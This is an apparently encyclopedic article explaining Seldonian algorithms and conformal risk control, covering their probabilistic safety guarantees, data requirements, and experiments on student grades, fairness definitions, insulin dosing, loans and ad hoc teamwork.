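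The only random quantity in the constraint is D, the complete set of training data, which includes any random numbers that the algorithm uses. If 1,000 warehouses with the same kind of floor and traffic each collect their own records and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, no more than about 50 of them should end up with a robot that exceeds the collision limit. The constraint therefore applies to the algorithm and not to a model, and it does not mean that any particular robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

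A model cannot be safe with probability 0.95, because its true rate of unsafe behaviour is fixed. The probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows for which models it is 1.

An algorithm that can return any model the data support as safe with 95% confidence may return an unsafe one much more than 5% of the time. Suppose it searches twenty models, all unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe in the data. At least one will look safe 64% of the time, and the algorithm may return it. The Seldonian constraint covers the search as well as the final check, so such an algorithm violates it.

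The measure g can itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether a tumour is malignant. A hospital might define g so that the classifier is acceptable if it labels a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1% of the time. If δ = 0.05, the hospital accepts a 5% chance of getting a classifier that exceeds this limit, rather than a classifier that misses 5% of malignant tumours.

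If there are several constraints, the guarantee applies to each separately, with its own δᵢ. With two constraints at 0.05 each, the chance that the model breaks at least one could be as high as 0.10. A user who wants both to hold together with probability 0.95 can combine them into one, for instance by defining g as the larger of the two measures.

### Moving the burden from user to designer

Users could already influence a model's behaviour by adding a penalty or ruling out certain models in advance, but Thomas and colleagues object that both require knowledge users seldom have. Nobody can look at a neural network's weights and tell whether the robot it controls will hit someone. Chance-constrained programming, a technique from the 1950s, also limits the probability of a bad outcome, but most versions require the user to know the probability distribution of the situations the system will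 face.

They show how hard the user's job can be with linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. In their invented example, an employer wants to predict the aptitude of job applicants from a score for their résumés. The applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and nearly all values lie between −3 and 3. The résumé score is the true aptitude plus random noise. The employer considers the predictions unfair if they are too high on average for one group and too low for the other, and measures this with

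d = (average error in group A) − (average error in group B),

where the error is the predicted aptitude minus the actual one.

The best-fitting line predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the résumé score. Group A's average prediction is therefore 0.67 when the true average is 1, and group B's is −0.67 when the true average is −1. The line underrates A by 0.33 and overrates B by the same amount, so d = −0.67. The objective causes this disparity. Since résumé scores are noisy, minimising squared error pulls every prediction towards the overall average, which hurts the group above it and helps the group below. This happens even though the groups are equally large, the records are accurate, and the regression isn't given applicants' groups. More data would not help, because regression finds the same line even with unlimited data.

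An employer who worked this out could add a penalty on |d|, but would have to choose its weight, λ. To keep the average |d| below 0.1, λ has to be about 4.9. Thomas and colleagues found this number by generating 1,000 fresh data sets, which a real employer could not do. A limit on |d| is easier to choose because it has the same units as the predictions, so the employer can decide whether a gap of 0.1 matters without analysing any data.

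Thomas and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's designer, usually a researcher, should take over the statistical work. UMass Amherst suggests that when a model misbehaves, we ask how researchers could have designed the algorithm to let the user prevent the misbehaviour, rather than what the user did wrong.

Leaving the statistics to the algorithm's designer makes sense. A doctor who knows which blood sugar levels are dangerous should not also need to know how confidence bounds work, and one careful designer can spare thousands of users the same mistake. But the user still has to decide which harm to measure, how much of it to accept and how small δ should be, and has to supply data that resemble the cases the model will be used on. An employer who picks the wrong definition of fairness will get a valid guarantee of the wrong property. Thomas and colleagues accept that the choice of definition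 remains with the user.

### Defining harm without knowing its value

The user must define g but cannot know the value of g(θ) for any model, because that value is a true average over all future cases. The designer therefore has to provide an interface for specifying g. UMass Amherst advises against interfaces that ask for a list of safe models or for code that computes g, since users usually have neither.

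In the simplest interface, the user supplies a sample statistic, ĝ, which is a formula that turns each recorded case into a number whose long-run average is g. For a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips, ĝ is 0.999 for a trip with a collision and −0.001 for a trip without one. If exactly one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision, these numbers average zero. The manager can write this formula without knowing any robot's collision rate.

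Similarly, the employer can pair each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtract one prediction error from the other. The average of these differences estimates d. Because the limit is on |d|, the algorithm has to check both that d is not above 0.1 and that it is not below −0.1. It allows each check a failure probability of δ/2, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ.

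For classifiers, Thomas and colleagues built an interface in which the user types a formula made up of common error rates. For example,

| FN[male] − FN[female] | ≤ 0.1

says that the false negative rates of men and women may differ by at most ten percentage points. In their application, a false negative is a student who does well after the model predicted otherwise. Users can also limit the ratio of two rates. A ratio is awkward because there is generally no sample statistic whose average equals it. The algorithm therefore computes a confidence interval for each rate and works out the worst value of the formula that these intervals allow.

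Suppose the safety test puts the false negative rate between 10% and 16% for men and between 14% and 22% for women. The midpoints are five points apart, but the true rates could be 10% and 22%, a gap of 12 points, so the model fails. With more data the intervals would shrink, and the model might pass. The method is general, but it is cautious because it assumes that both rates are at the least favourable ends of their intervals at once.

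Thomas and colleagues designed a third interface for policies, which they used for insulin doses. The user only has to recognise harm after the fact. A medical researcher looks at records of past days and labels those on which blood sugar fell too low. The algorithm then uses

g(θ) = (rate of harmful outcomes under the new policy) − (rate under the old policy),

and estimates the first rate from the old policy's records by importance sampling. Like other comparisons with an old policy, this guarantees only that harm does not become more frequent. It does separate harm from reward, though, so extra deliveries can no longer make up for extra collisions.

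### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The general-purpose algorithm in the *Science* paper works like high-confidence policy improvement, with the user's g in place of the old policy's return. It uses a fifth of the data, D₁, to find a candidate θ_c that it predicts will pass the safety test. It then uses the remaining data, D₂, to compute ĝ for the candidate and an upper confidence bound U on g(θ_c). If U ≤ 0, it returns the candidate; otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

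A search that only required an acceptable average on D₁ would tend to pick a model right at the limit, which would then fail because U adds a margin. The algorithm therefore requires

(average of ĝ on D₁) + 2 × t × s / √m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of ĝ on D₁, m is the number of cases in D₂, and t is the factor from Student's t distribution. Without the 2, this would be a straightforward prediction of U. Thomas and colleagues double the margin because the search favours models that happen to look good on D₁, so the prediction is usually too optimistic.

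Suppose the limit on the unsafe rate is 5% and D₂ has 2,000 cases. A model with an unsafe rate of 4% in D₁ has a predicted bound of 4.7%, which is below the limit. Doubling the margin raises the bound to 5.4%, so the search rejects the model. A model with a rate of 3% has a bound of 4.3% with the doubled margin and remains eligible.

In the regression version, any model that misses the requirement scores worse than every model that meets it, and larger misses score worse than smaller ones. The search can therefore move step by step towards models that should pass, even if no model has met the requirement yet. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary regression, which Thomas and colleagues think could be a problem for very large data sets.

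Several of these choices are rules of thumb. Thomas and colleagues ask whether there is a better way to divide the data, and whether testing several candidates might be better than testing one. They also do not know whether doubling the margin is enough to stop the algorithm from returning NSF as the data grow without limit, even if a clearly safe model exists. These choices affect how often the user gets a model, but not safety.

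Later Seldonian algorithms mostly keep this structure, including one by Chittepu and colleagues for language models. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lets users apply this structure to their own data, but only with models that have a fixed set of parameters, which rules out random forests, for example.

### Why it fails with probability at most δ

The algorithm fails if it returns a model with g > 0. To see how likely this is, we hold D₁ fixed, which also fixes the candidate θ_c. There are two cases.

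- If g(θ_c) ≤ 0, the candidate is acceptable. NSF also counts as acceptable by definition, so the algorithm cannot fail.
- If g(θ_c) > 0, the algorithm fails only if it returns the candidate, and it does that only if U ≤ 0. But then U is below g(θ_c), which means that the upper bound has missed the true value. A valid bound misses with probability at most δ.

The probability of failure is at most δ for every possible D₁, so it is also at most δ when averaged over all possible D₁, and the constraint is satisfied. The proof doesn't depend on how the search works or what kind of model it produces. A poor search leads to more NSF answers but not to more unsafe models. According to UMass Amherst, researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs of such guarantees.

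The second case needs D₂ to be independent of the candidate. If the algorithm used D₂ to choose the candidate, the cases in D₂ would no longer be a fair sample of the candidate's behaviour. A model that memorised every case in D₂ and behaved well only on those cases would have an unsafe rate of zero in the test and always pass, however dangerous it was elsewhere. Real models memorise less perfectly, but the test would still underestimate their unsafe rate.

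If the user supplies a few models in advance, the algorithm can skip the data split and test every model on all of the data, provided that it divides δ among the tests. Thomas and colleagues do this for insulin policies. Ten tests at 0.005 each have the same total failure probability as one test at 0.05, and with Hoeffding's inequality the margin grows by only a third. No such list exists for a neural network with millions of weights, so the data have to be split.

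The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because NSF counts as a success. Suppose an algorithm returns NSF in 90% of runs, a safe model in 5% and an unsafe model in 5%. It satisfies the constraint with δ = 0.05, yet half of the models it returns are unsafe.

The safety test would work just as well on a model that somebody else had trained, as long as D₂ was not used to train it, but the test can only accept or reject such a model. The main criticism in *Conformal Policy Control* is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a third party's model. The method in that paper makes an unsafe policy usable by moving it back towards a safe one. However, it limits only the average loss, and neither kind of guarantee is stronger in every respect.

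### How much data a test needs

Suppose a model may behave unsafely in at most 5% of cases, δ is 0.05, and the candidate behaves unsafely in 2% of the test cases. Whether it passes depends on the number of cases and on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = (observed rate) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 test cases, the second term is √(2.996 / 2,000) = 0.039, so U is about 5.9% and the algorithm returns NSF. With 2,000 test cases, the term falls to 0.027, U is about 4.7%, and the model passes. Having 2,000 test cases requires a data set of 2,500, because a fifth of the data is used for the search.

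The bound from Student's t distribution is much lower. With 1,000 cases, s is 0.14 and the margin is 1.65 × 0.14 / √1,000 = 0.007. U is about 2.7%, so the model passes easily. The table compares both bounds with an exact one, which is the highest true rate that would produce so few unsafe cases at least 5% of the time.

| Test cases | Unsafe cases | Hoeffding | Student's t | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
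| 100 | 2 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including one in which half the cases are unsafe. Results vary much more in that situation than when 2% are unsafe, but the formula gives the same margin for both. With 1,000 cases, a model passes only if at most 11 are unsafe. A model with a true unsafe rate just above 5% would pass less than once in a million tests, although the user was willing to accept one wrong approval in twenty.

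The t bound has the opposite problem, because its normal approximation is good with 1,000 cases but not with 100. With 100 cases, the t bound is 4.3%, so the candidate passes, but the exact bound is 6.2%. A model with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer unsafe cases in 100 about 12% of the time, so this pass is weaker evidence of safety than δ = 0.05 suggests. With 1,000 cases, a model just over the limit passes about 6% of the time, which most users would probably tolerate.

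Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true, such as the t-test's assumption of normality. They defend such algorithms by pointing out that medical researchers rely on the same tests for high-risk decisions. They want designers to state the assumptions openly, since users may not know them. They also reject calling a t-test algorithm fully Seldonian "for normally distributed data" when the real data will never be exactly normal.

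In the résumé example, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The quasi-Seldonian version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate still stayed below δ. Few employers have records of 300,000 applicants, so many users can get only an approximate guarantee or none. When each case is either safe or unsafe, though, they can use the exact calculation, which needs little more data than the t-test and no approximation. There is then little reason to use the t-test or Hoeffding's inequality, which are more useful for measures that can take many values, such as prediction errors.

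The number of test cases needed depends as much on the candidate's distance from the limit as on the choice of bound. If the candidate's observed rate were 4% instead of 2%, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 test cases and the t-test about 1,040. A candidate well within the limit can pass with fewer cases, which is another reason for the search to leave a margin.

### No Solution Found

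An algorithm can return NSF because it has too little data or because the user has asked for something impossible, which is easy to do. In the résumé example, an employer might want both groups to have the same average prediction and the same average error. But group A's true average aptitude is 2 points higher than group B's. If the average predictions are equal, the average errors must differ by 2, so no model can satisfy both requirements. With tight limits, a Seldonian algorithm will return NSF however much data the employer collects.

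A Seldonian algorithm can return "No Solution Found" (NSF) either because it has too little data or because the constraint cannot be satisfied. The user needs to know which, because more data would solve the first problem, while the second calls for a different constraint. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question how an algorithm could explain why it returned NSF.

NSF also has to be an acceptable outcome. The framework defines it as one, with g(NSF) ≤ 0, which is sensible where an existing way of making decisions can continue. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the model from before training. But the definition does not make the fallback safe. If the old warehouse robot exceeds the collision limit, returning NSF keeps it in use, and the run still satisfies the guarantee. Sometimes there is no fallback, as in a new ward that has to choose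 some dose for each patient. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable where someone must make a decision other than NSF.

When the data are too few, Thomas and colleagues suggest weakening the constraint rather than dropping it and using ordinary regression. The algorithm could then return a model unless someone with the same data could show, with high confidence, that it exceeds the limit. This would protect the user against a charge of negligence, but it reverses the burden of proof. For example, with a limit of 5% and six unsafe cases out of 100, nobody could show with high confidence that the true rate exceeds the limit, so the model would go into use even though its observed rate is 6%.

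An obvious objection to the framework is that an algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies every constraint, because it never returns a model. Thomas and colleagues agree that this algorithm is Seldonian, but reply that the designer also has to maximise f(a). A sensible f gives a very low score to an algorithm that never produces a model, so the designer should look for one that returns NSF less often.

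The reply is correct, but only the constraint comes with a proof. There is no comparable guarantee that a Seldonian algorithm will be useful on a given problem with a given amount of data, so users have to find that out by experiment. A failure rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and should always be reported with the share of runs in which the algorithm returned a model and how well those models performed.

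### What the framework leaves out

Thomas and colleagues offer a remedy for cases in which a user knows what should not happen but has no effective way to specify this to the algorithm. They do not try to give machines morality or human-like values. They also do not address harmful behaviour "that the user never considered", for which they point to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The first exclusion matters little in narrow applications. An insulin pump can avoid low blood sugar without understanding why it is bad. The exclusion matters more when harm is hard to recognise in individual cases, because the algorithm relies entirely on labels or a formula to identify it. If two doctors would label the same day differently, the guarantee applies to whichever label is in the data.

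The second exclusion is the same gap that critics found in constrained reinforcement learning, and a confidence level does not close it. Optimisation may even make unforeseen harm more likely, since the search can use any behaviour that improves the objective and that the constraints do not cover. Once someone notices a problem, such as the robot that parks in front of the fire exit, the interface makes it fairly easy to add another constraint. The manager can label the recorded trips on which a robot blocked the exit and retrain the model.

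## Experiments with Seldonian algorithms: student grades, loans and insulin

Only experiments can show how often a Seldonian algorithm returns a model, how good that model is, and how well the quasi-Seldonian versions work when their approximations are slightly wrong. Thomas and colleagues tested this on student grades and insulin doses, in experiments they describe as proofs of principle.

An ordinary algorithm can break a limit because its objective conflicts with the limit, as in the résumé example, or because it has too little data to tell a good model from a bad one. More data helps only in the second case. The experiments include both cases.

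### Predicting grades

The first experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), from nine entrance exam scores. The limit was that the average prediction error for women and the average for men could differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. The gaps were as follows:

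| Method | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression, penalty weight 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, penalty weight 1 | 0.01 |

The first three methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A gap of 0.27 is more than a quarter of a letter grade, and it matters more because most of the students' grades are close together near the top of the scale. The neural network and the random forest can fit much more complicated patterns than a straight line, but their gaps were almost the same, so using a more flexible model did not solve the problem.

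Penalizing the gap worked with a weight of 1 but had almost no effect with a weight of 0.1. The résumé example needed a weight of about 4.9. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm met the limit even when its search used a weight of 0.1, because its safety test does not depend on that weight.

As a result, the mean squared error was slightly higher. Thomas and colleagues say that people often misread this experiment as showing more accurate predictions for everyone.

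The grade experiment is also weak evidence about how often the quasi-Seldonian algorithm would fail on new data. The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time and predicting that student's grade. The algorithm returned a model every time, but any two of these training sets differ by only one student, so the runs are nearly identical. They do show that the gap was small for these students.

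### Five definitions of fairness

The second experiment did repeat the whole procedure on different samples. It used the same students, but the task was now to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues tried five definitions of fairness between men and women, one at a time, with δ = 0.05:

| Definition | What it compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | Ratio of at least 0.80 |
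| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of at most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of at most 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Violation of at most 0.35 |

The first limit comes from an American employment rule, under which an employer who hires half of the male applicants must hire at least 40% of the female ones. The researchers chose the other limits for illustration, and some are loose.

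The researchers ran 250 trials for each amount of training data. In each trial, they drew a random training set, trained all the methods on it, and tested the resulting classifiers on a larger sample of the remaining students. The comparison included ordinary classifiers, Fairlearn, and Fairness Constraints, a 2017 method that limits how strongly predictions vary with group membership.

The Seldonian version, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and the quasi-Seldonian version both had failure rates below 5% for every definition and every amount of data. The ordinary classifiers usually broke the limits regardless of the amount of data, which again suggests that the limits conflict with the objective.

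Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each broke the limit for at least one definition. The comparison is partly unfair, because Fairness Constraints was built only for disparate impact and Fairlearn had to enforce equalized odds as a stand-in for three of the other definitions. In some of those runs its tolerance was 1.0, which hardly restricts anything. But both methods often returned unfair classifiers from small training sets even under definitions they were built for. They always return a classifier, even when there are too few data to show whether it is fair.

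The two Seldonian versions avoided this by often returning no classifier when data were scarce. In some cases their accuracy was also low. With enough data they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. The paper plots these rates as curves without exact figures and calls both versions preliminary.

### Insulin for a simulated patient

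People with type 1 diabetes do not produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it. Injecting too little leaves their blood sugar high, which harms them over the long term, while injecting too much causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death.

The policy in the third experiment is a formula for the dose before a meal:

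dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + (grams of carbohydrate) / CR.

Here 108 is the target blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and CF and CR have to be tuned for each patient. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 158 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it is about 12 units. For the simulated patient in this experiment, the first pair is close to the best possible, while the second causes frequent hypoglycaemia.

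The patient was simulated with a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. He ate three meals a day, at random times and of random sizes. The experiment assumed that a doctor had proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the patient used a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm was to replace them with a narrower pair of ranges, chosen from 27 options that each covered a quarter of the original area.

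The reward subtracts a penalty for every minute of the day. The penalty is x²/1623 when blood sugar is x below 108 and x²/3246 when it is x above, so a low reading incurs twice the penalty of a high reading equally far from 108. The measure of harm uses the same penalty but only for minutes below 108. The constraint required this measure to be no worse than under the doctor's ranges, with δ = 0.05. The baseline algorithm used importance sampling on the same records to estimate the reward for all 27 options, and returned the option with the highest estimate.

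The baseline often returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials at each amount of data. It began returning new policies with about one month of records, and with about five months it returned one in every trial. All of its new policies also increased the reward.

The baseline failed at its own objective. When it chose a policy that scored worse than the doctor's ranges, low blood sugar also became more common. Blood sugar varies so much from day to day that a bad policy can look best in a few weeks of records. The reward penalizes a minute at 60 about as much as a minute at 176, so a policy can score better by adding lows if it removes enough highs, but that trade-off did not cause these failures.

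This is why more data helped. With about 75 days of records, the baseline's choices were safe roughly 95% of the time, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently at about the same point. Someone who knew that 75 days were enough could have used the baseline from then on, but in practice nobody would know, because finding out took thousands of simulated days. *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a Seldonian ML tutorial that rebuilds the experiment, describes the same difficulty, that a reward can discourage hypoglycaemia but the user does not know how likely it still is.

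No failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the true failure rate was below 1.5%, much lower than the 5% allowed. One reason is that the algorithm tests all 27 options and the old policy on the same data, so each test has a failure probability of only 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. This widens the margin from about 1.65 standard errors to 2.9. The algorithm also used predicted responses from a second simulated patient, similar but not identical to the first, to remove some of the noise from its estimates. The best settings for the second patient would have caused the first one frequent hypoglycaemia, so the algorithm could not have succeeded by copying them. Without the second patient, failures were more frequent but stayed well under 5%.

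The new policies slightly increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not limit. Thomas and colleagues then replaced the constraint with one on the time spent above 180, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. They confirmed that this was correct by checking that each of the 27 options would either break the new limit or reduce the reward. When they started from much worse ranges, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar.

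They also repeated the tests on all ten adults in the simulator, with only 32 trials for each patient and constraint, and got similar results. An algorithm that fails 8.9% of the time would still have no failures in 32 trials about one time in twenty. The extra tests are therefore better evidence that the method works for different patients than that it meets the 5% limit for each of them.

The guarantee also does not cover the months of data collection. The doctor's ranges include the pair that causes frequent hypoglycaemia, and the patient has to keep trying such settings because importance sampling cannot evaluate doses that nobody has used. Under the original ranges, his blood sugar was at or below 70 for about 15 minutes a day (1% of the time). Keeping him safe during this period is a problem of safe exploration, and in the experiment his safety depended entirely on the doctor's choice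 of ranges.

Thomas and colleagues warn against using either algorithm on patients in its current form. For example, the dosing formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulated patients never exercised.

### Loans, tutorials and delayed effects

The grade data contain the right answer for every student, regardless of what a model predicts. Many decisions produce less complete data. If a bank rejects a loan applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. A contextual bandit models such problems. An algorithm sees information about a case, chooses one action and observes only the result of that action.

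In 2019 Blossom Metevier and colleagues presented RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for contextual bandits. According to Thomas's project website, they applied it to loan repayment, predicting future crime and improving online tutorials. They tested the tutorials in a user study, with the constraint that changes should not benefit the majority of students at the expense of a protected minority. This was the only experiment in this section in which people used what the algorithm produced.

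*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives another example of why such constraints are needed. A system that sends reminders to pick up prescriptions learned to raise the overall pickup rate, but in doing so widened the gap between two groups. The paper also argues that RobinHood is hard to use on large data sets with many variables, because its search treats the objective as a black box, and that its results may be too conservative. Neither criticism affects RobinHood's safety guarantee.

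The most important effects of a decision may appear years later. For example, a loan that looks fair when it is made can leave the borrower worse off after two years. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that lets the user limit such effects. ELF needs records of what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions, such as their savings rate two years later, and uses importance sampling to estimate what would happen under a new model.

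ELF was tested on records of young people in American foster care. The classifier predicts whether somebody will have a full-time job after leaving care, and the prediction might influence who receives financial aid. The constraint required the average later effect to be at least as good as under the old classifier for Black and white people separately, with δ = 0.10 for each group.

In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke either limit. It returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned a model 91% of the time with 4,096. With 1,000 records its models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the rival methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and ordinary logistic regression always returned a model, but never one that met both limits. An earlier quasi-Seldonian algorithm, set to enforce the usual definitions of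 fairness, also failed. A high-confidence guarantee of one kind of fairness did not protect against violations of another.

The people in these records were real, but the later effects were not. Weber and colleagues generated them with a formula,

effect = α × prediction + (1 − α) × noise,

where the prediction is 1 for "job" and 0 for "no job", and the noise depends on race but not on the prediction. In the main experiment α was 0.9. With this formula, a new classifier meets the limit essentially whenever it predicts "job" at least as often as the old one in each group. The rival methods had no reason to do that, so their failure is not surprising. ELF's success shows that it can find such a rule from records without knowing the formula. Real effects of a prediction on somebody's life would be much noisier and harder to detect. In line with this, ELF returned fewer models as α approached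 zero.

### Working with unknown teammates

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem of cooperating with teammates whose behaviour nobody has coordinated in advance. In its example, a warehouse may use robots from several manufacturers, some cautious and some reckless, and the engineers may control only one of them.

Their algorithm starts with lists of candidate policies for the robot and possible types of teammate. It uses part of the records to work out which types the teammates are and how the environment responds, and the rest to estimate how each candidate would behave. The estimate combines importance sampling with the learned model. If the model is wrong, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average. The algorithm then returns the best candidate that passes the safety test.

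Zorzi and colleagues tested this on three games. In Chain World, three players must choose the same action again and again to reach a distant prize. The limit was on how often they agree, which the reward doesn't quite measure. A baseline that picked the candidate with the highest estimated reward chose one that broke the limit 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the amount of data, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. With records of only 20 games, the algorithm's t-test version returned a policy about a quarter of the time.

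The other two games are larger, and the algorithm needed records of at least 5,000 games before it returned policies with any regularity. In two-player Blackjack, the t-test version occasionally returned a policy that broke the limit when the data set was very small, as one would expect from a method that relies on a normal approximation. The version with a stricter bound did not break the limit, but it returned policies less often.

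In the third game, where players cooperate to collect food, the limit was on the reward itself. Here the baseline also stopped making unsafe choices once it had 5,000 games, because the policy with the highest reward then met the limit. In Blackjack, the limit was again on agreement, and the baseline often chose policies that broke it.

These games are small, with at most about 31,000 combinations of state and action. Larger problems would require neural networks in place of the exact calculations, but Zorzi and colleagues report that they tried this and it did not work. In their experiments, the teammates also behaved the same way during data collection and use, and the true type was always on the algorithm's list.

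### From stored data to real use

Apart from the tutorial study, all of these tests used simulators, games or stored records. This lets researchers repeat an experiment hundreds of times and compare each model with its true behaviour, or with a good approximation of it. A hospital would run the algorithm once, on one set of records, so it could not measure δ. It could, however, find out whether the measure of harm captures what doctors care about and whether new patients resemble the old ones. Researchers cannot learn either from these experiments, because they defined the harm themselves and drew the training and test cases from the same source.

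Few attempts to use Seldonian algorithms in practice are known. Around the end of 2019, Thomas listed human trials of one for adjusting the warnings that partly automated cars give their drivers, but no results seem to have followed. *SNPL* (2025) comes closer to commercial practice, testing a related method, SNPL, on real data from a service that personalises text messages. The method avoids splitting the data by limiting how much any single record can influence the policy, and it detected safe improvements up to four times as often as the methods it was compared with. But this test used recorded data, and no company, hospital or university appears to have announced that it makes decisions with a Seldonian algorithm.

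Software for applying Seldonian algorithms is already available. A toolkit from UMass Amherst includes a library called Engine, which runs a Seldonian algorithm on a user's data, and another called Experiments, which runs it repeatedly with different amounts of data. Experiments estimates how many records a given constraint will need and how the result compares with other methods, including Fairlearn. The toolkit also has a graphical interface for entering constraints. Its home page lists a good deal of later research, but no one who uses it to make real decisions.

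## Calibrating a trained model to a chosen risk

Seldonian algorithms build the user's limit into training, which does not help a hospital that has bought a model for reading scans and cannot retrain it. A safety test could tell the hospital whether to accept the model, but a model that fails may only need to be more cautious. Suppose the model reports a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the hospital sends every scan below a chosen cut-off to a radiologist. A higher cut-off means fewer wrong answers from the model and more work for the radiologists. To calibrate the model, the hospital uses scans with known answers to find the lowest cut-off that keeps the risk, meaning the average loss on new cases, within its risk tolerance α.

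### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for doing this. The user defines a loss for each case, which can never exceed some number B. With n calibration cases, the rule picks the least cautious setting for which

n/(n+1) × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The hospital might count a loss of 1 if the model gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives the right answer or the scan goes to a radiologist. Then B = 1. With 99 scans and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (wrong answers + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the model may get at most 9 of the 99 scans wrong. The results might look like this:

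| Cut-off | Scans the model answers | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/100 | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 15 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 88 | 12 | 0.13 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 9 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 0.04 | 15% |

The hospital should use 0.7.

The added 1 stands for the next patient. Suppose the hospital already knew the right answer for that patient's scan and could include it with the other 99. It would pick the least cautious cut-off with an average loss of at most 0.1 over all 100. If the scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, the next patient's scan could just as well have been any of the 100. The expected loss for that patient is therefore the average over all 100, which is at most 0.1. In reality the hospital doesn't know the answer, so it assumes the worst possible loss,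 B, for that patient. This can only make the cut-off more cautious, which never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 0.1.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. But the model must stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, so the hospital can't calibrate on scans that the developer used for training. The most cautious setting must also be acceptable, which it is here because sending every scan to a radiologist gives a loss of zero. The rule falls back on that setting when no other qualifies, which always happens when α = 0.1 and there are fewer than nine calibration cases. The 2026 paper also gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind under the same assumption of exchangeability.

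Under mild conditions, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n+1), or 0.08 in the hospital's case, so the rule is not needlessly strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks polyps (growths in the gut) on medical images. The loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and a more cautious setting marked more pixels. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the loss on 781 other images averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data.

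### When more caution can increase the loss

Doctors act on the answers the model gives, so the hospital may care more about the share of those answers that are wrong, shown in the last column of the table. This share falls to 8% at a cut-off of 0.8 but rises to 15% at 0.9, because the higher cut-off removes 38 correct answers and only two wrong ones. The last step of the argument above fails when the loss can rise with caution, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule's expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. A search over many settings may find one that looks good only by chance, and more cautious settings are not guaranteed to be safe.

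One remedy replaces each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The adjusted loss never rises with caution, so the guarantee holds again, but the rule becomes much too strict unless the original loss already nearly had this property. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) keeps the original loss and bases its guarantee on how little the chosen setting changes when one calibration case is left out.

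### Testing every setting

A year before *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already proposed a method that works whether or not the loss can rise with caution:

1. The user lists the possible settings. Each comes with a hypothesis to disprove, namely that its risk is above α.
2. For each setting, the method computes a p-value from the calibration data. This is an upper limit on the probability of results at least this good if the hypothesis were true.
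3. A setting passes if its p-value is low enough. The threshold is such that the chance of passing any unsafe setting is at most δ.

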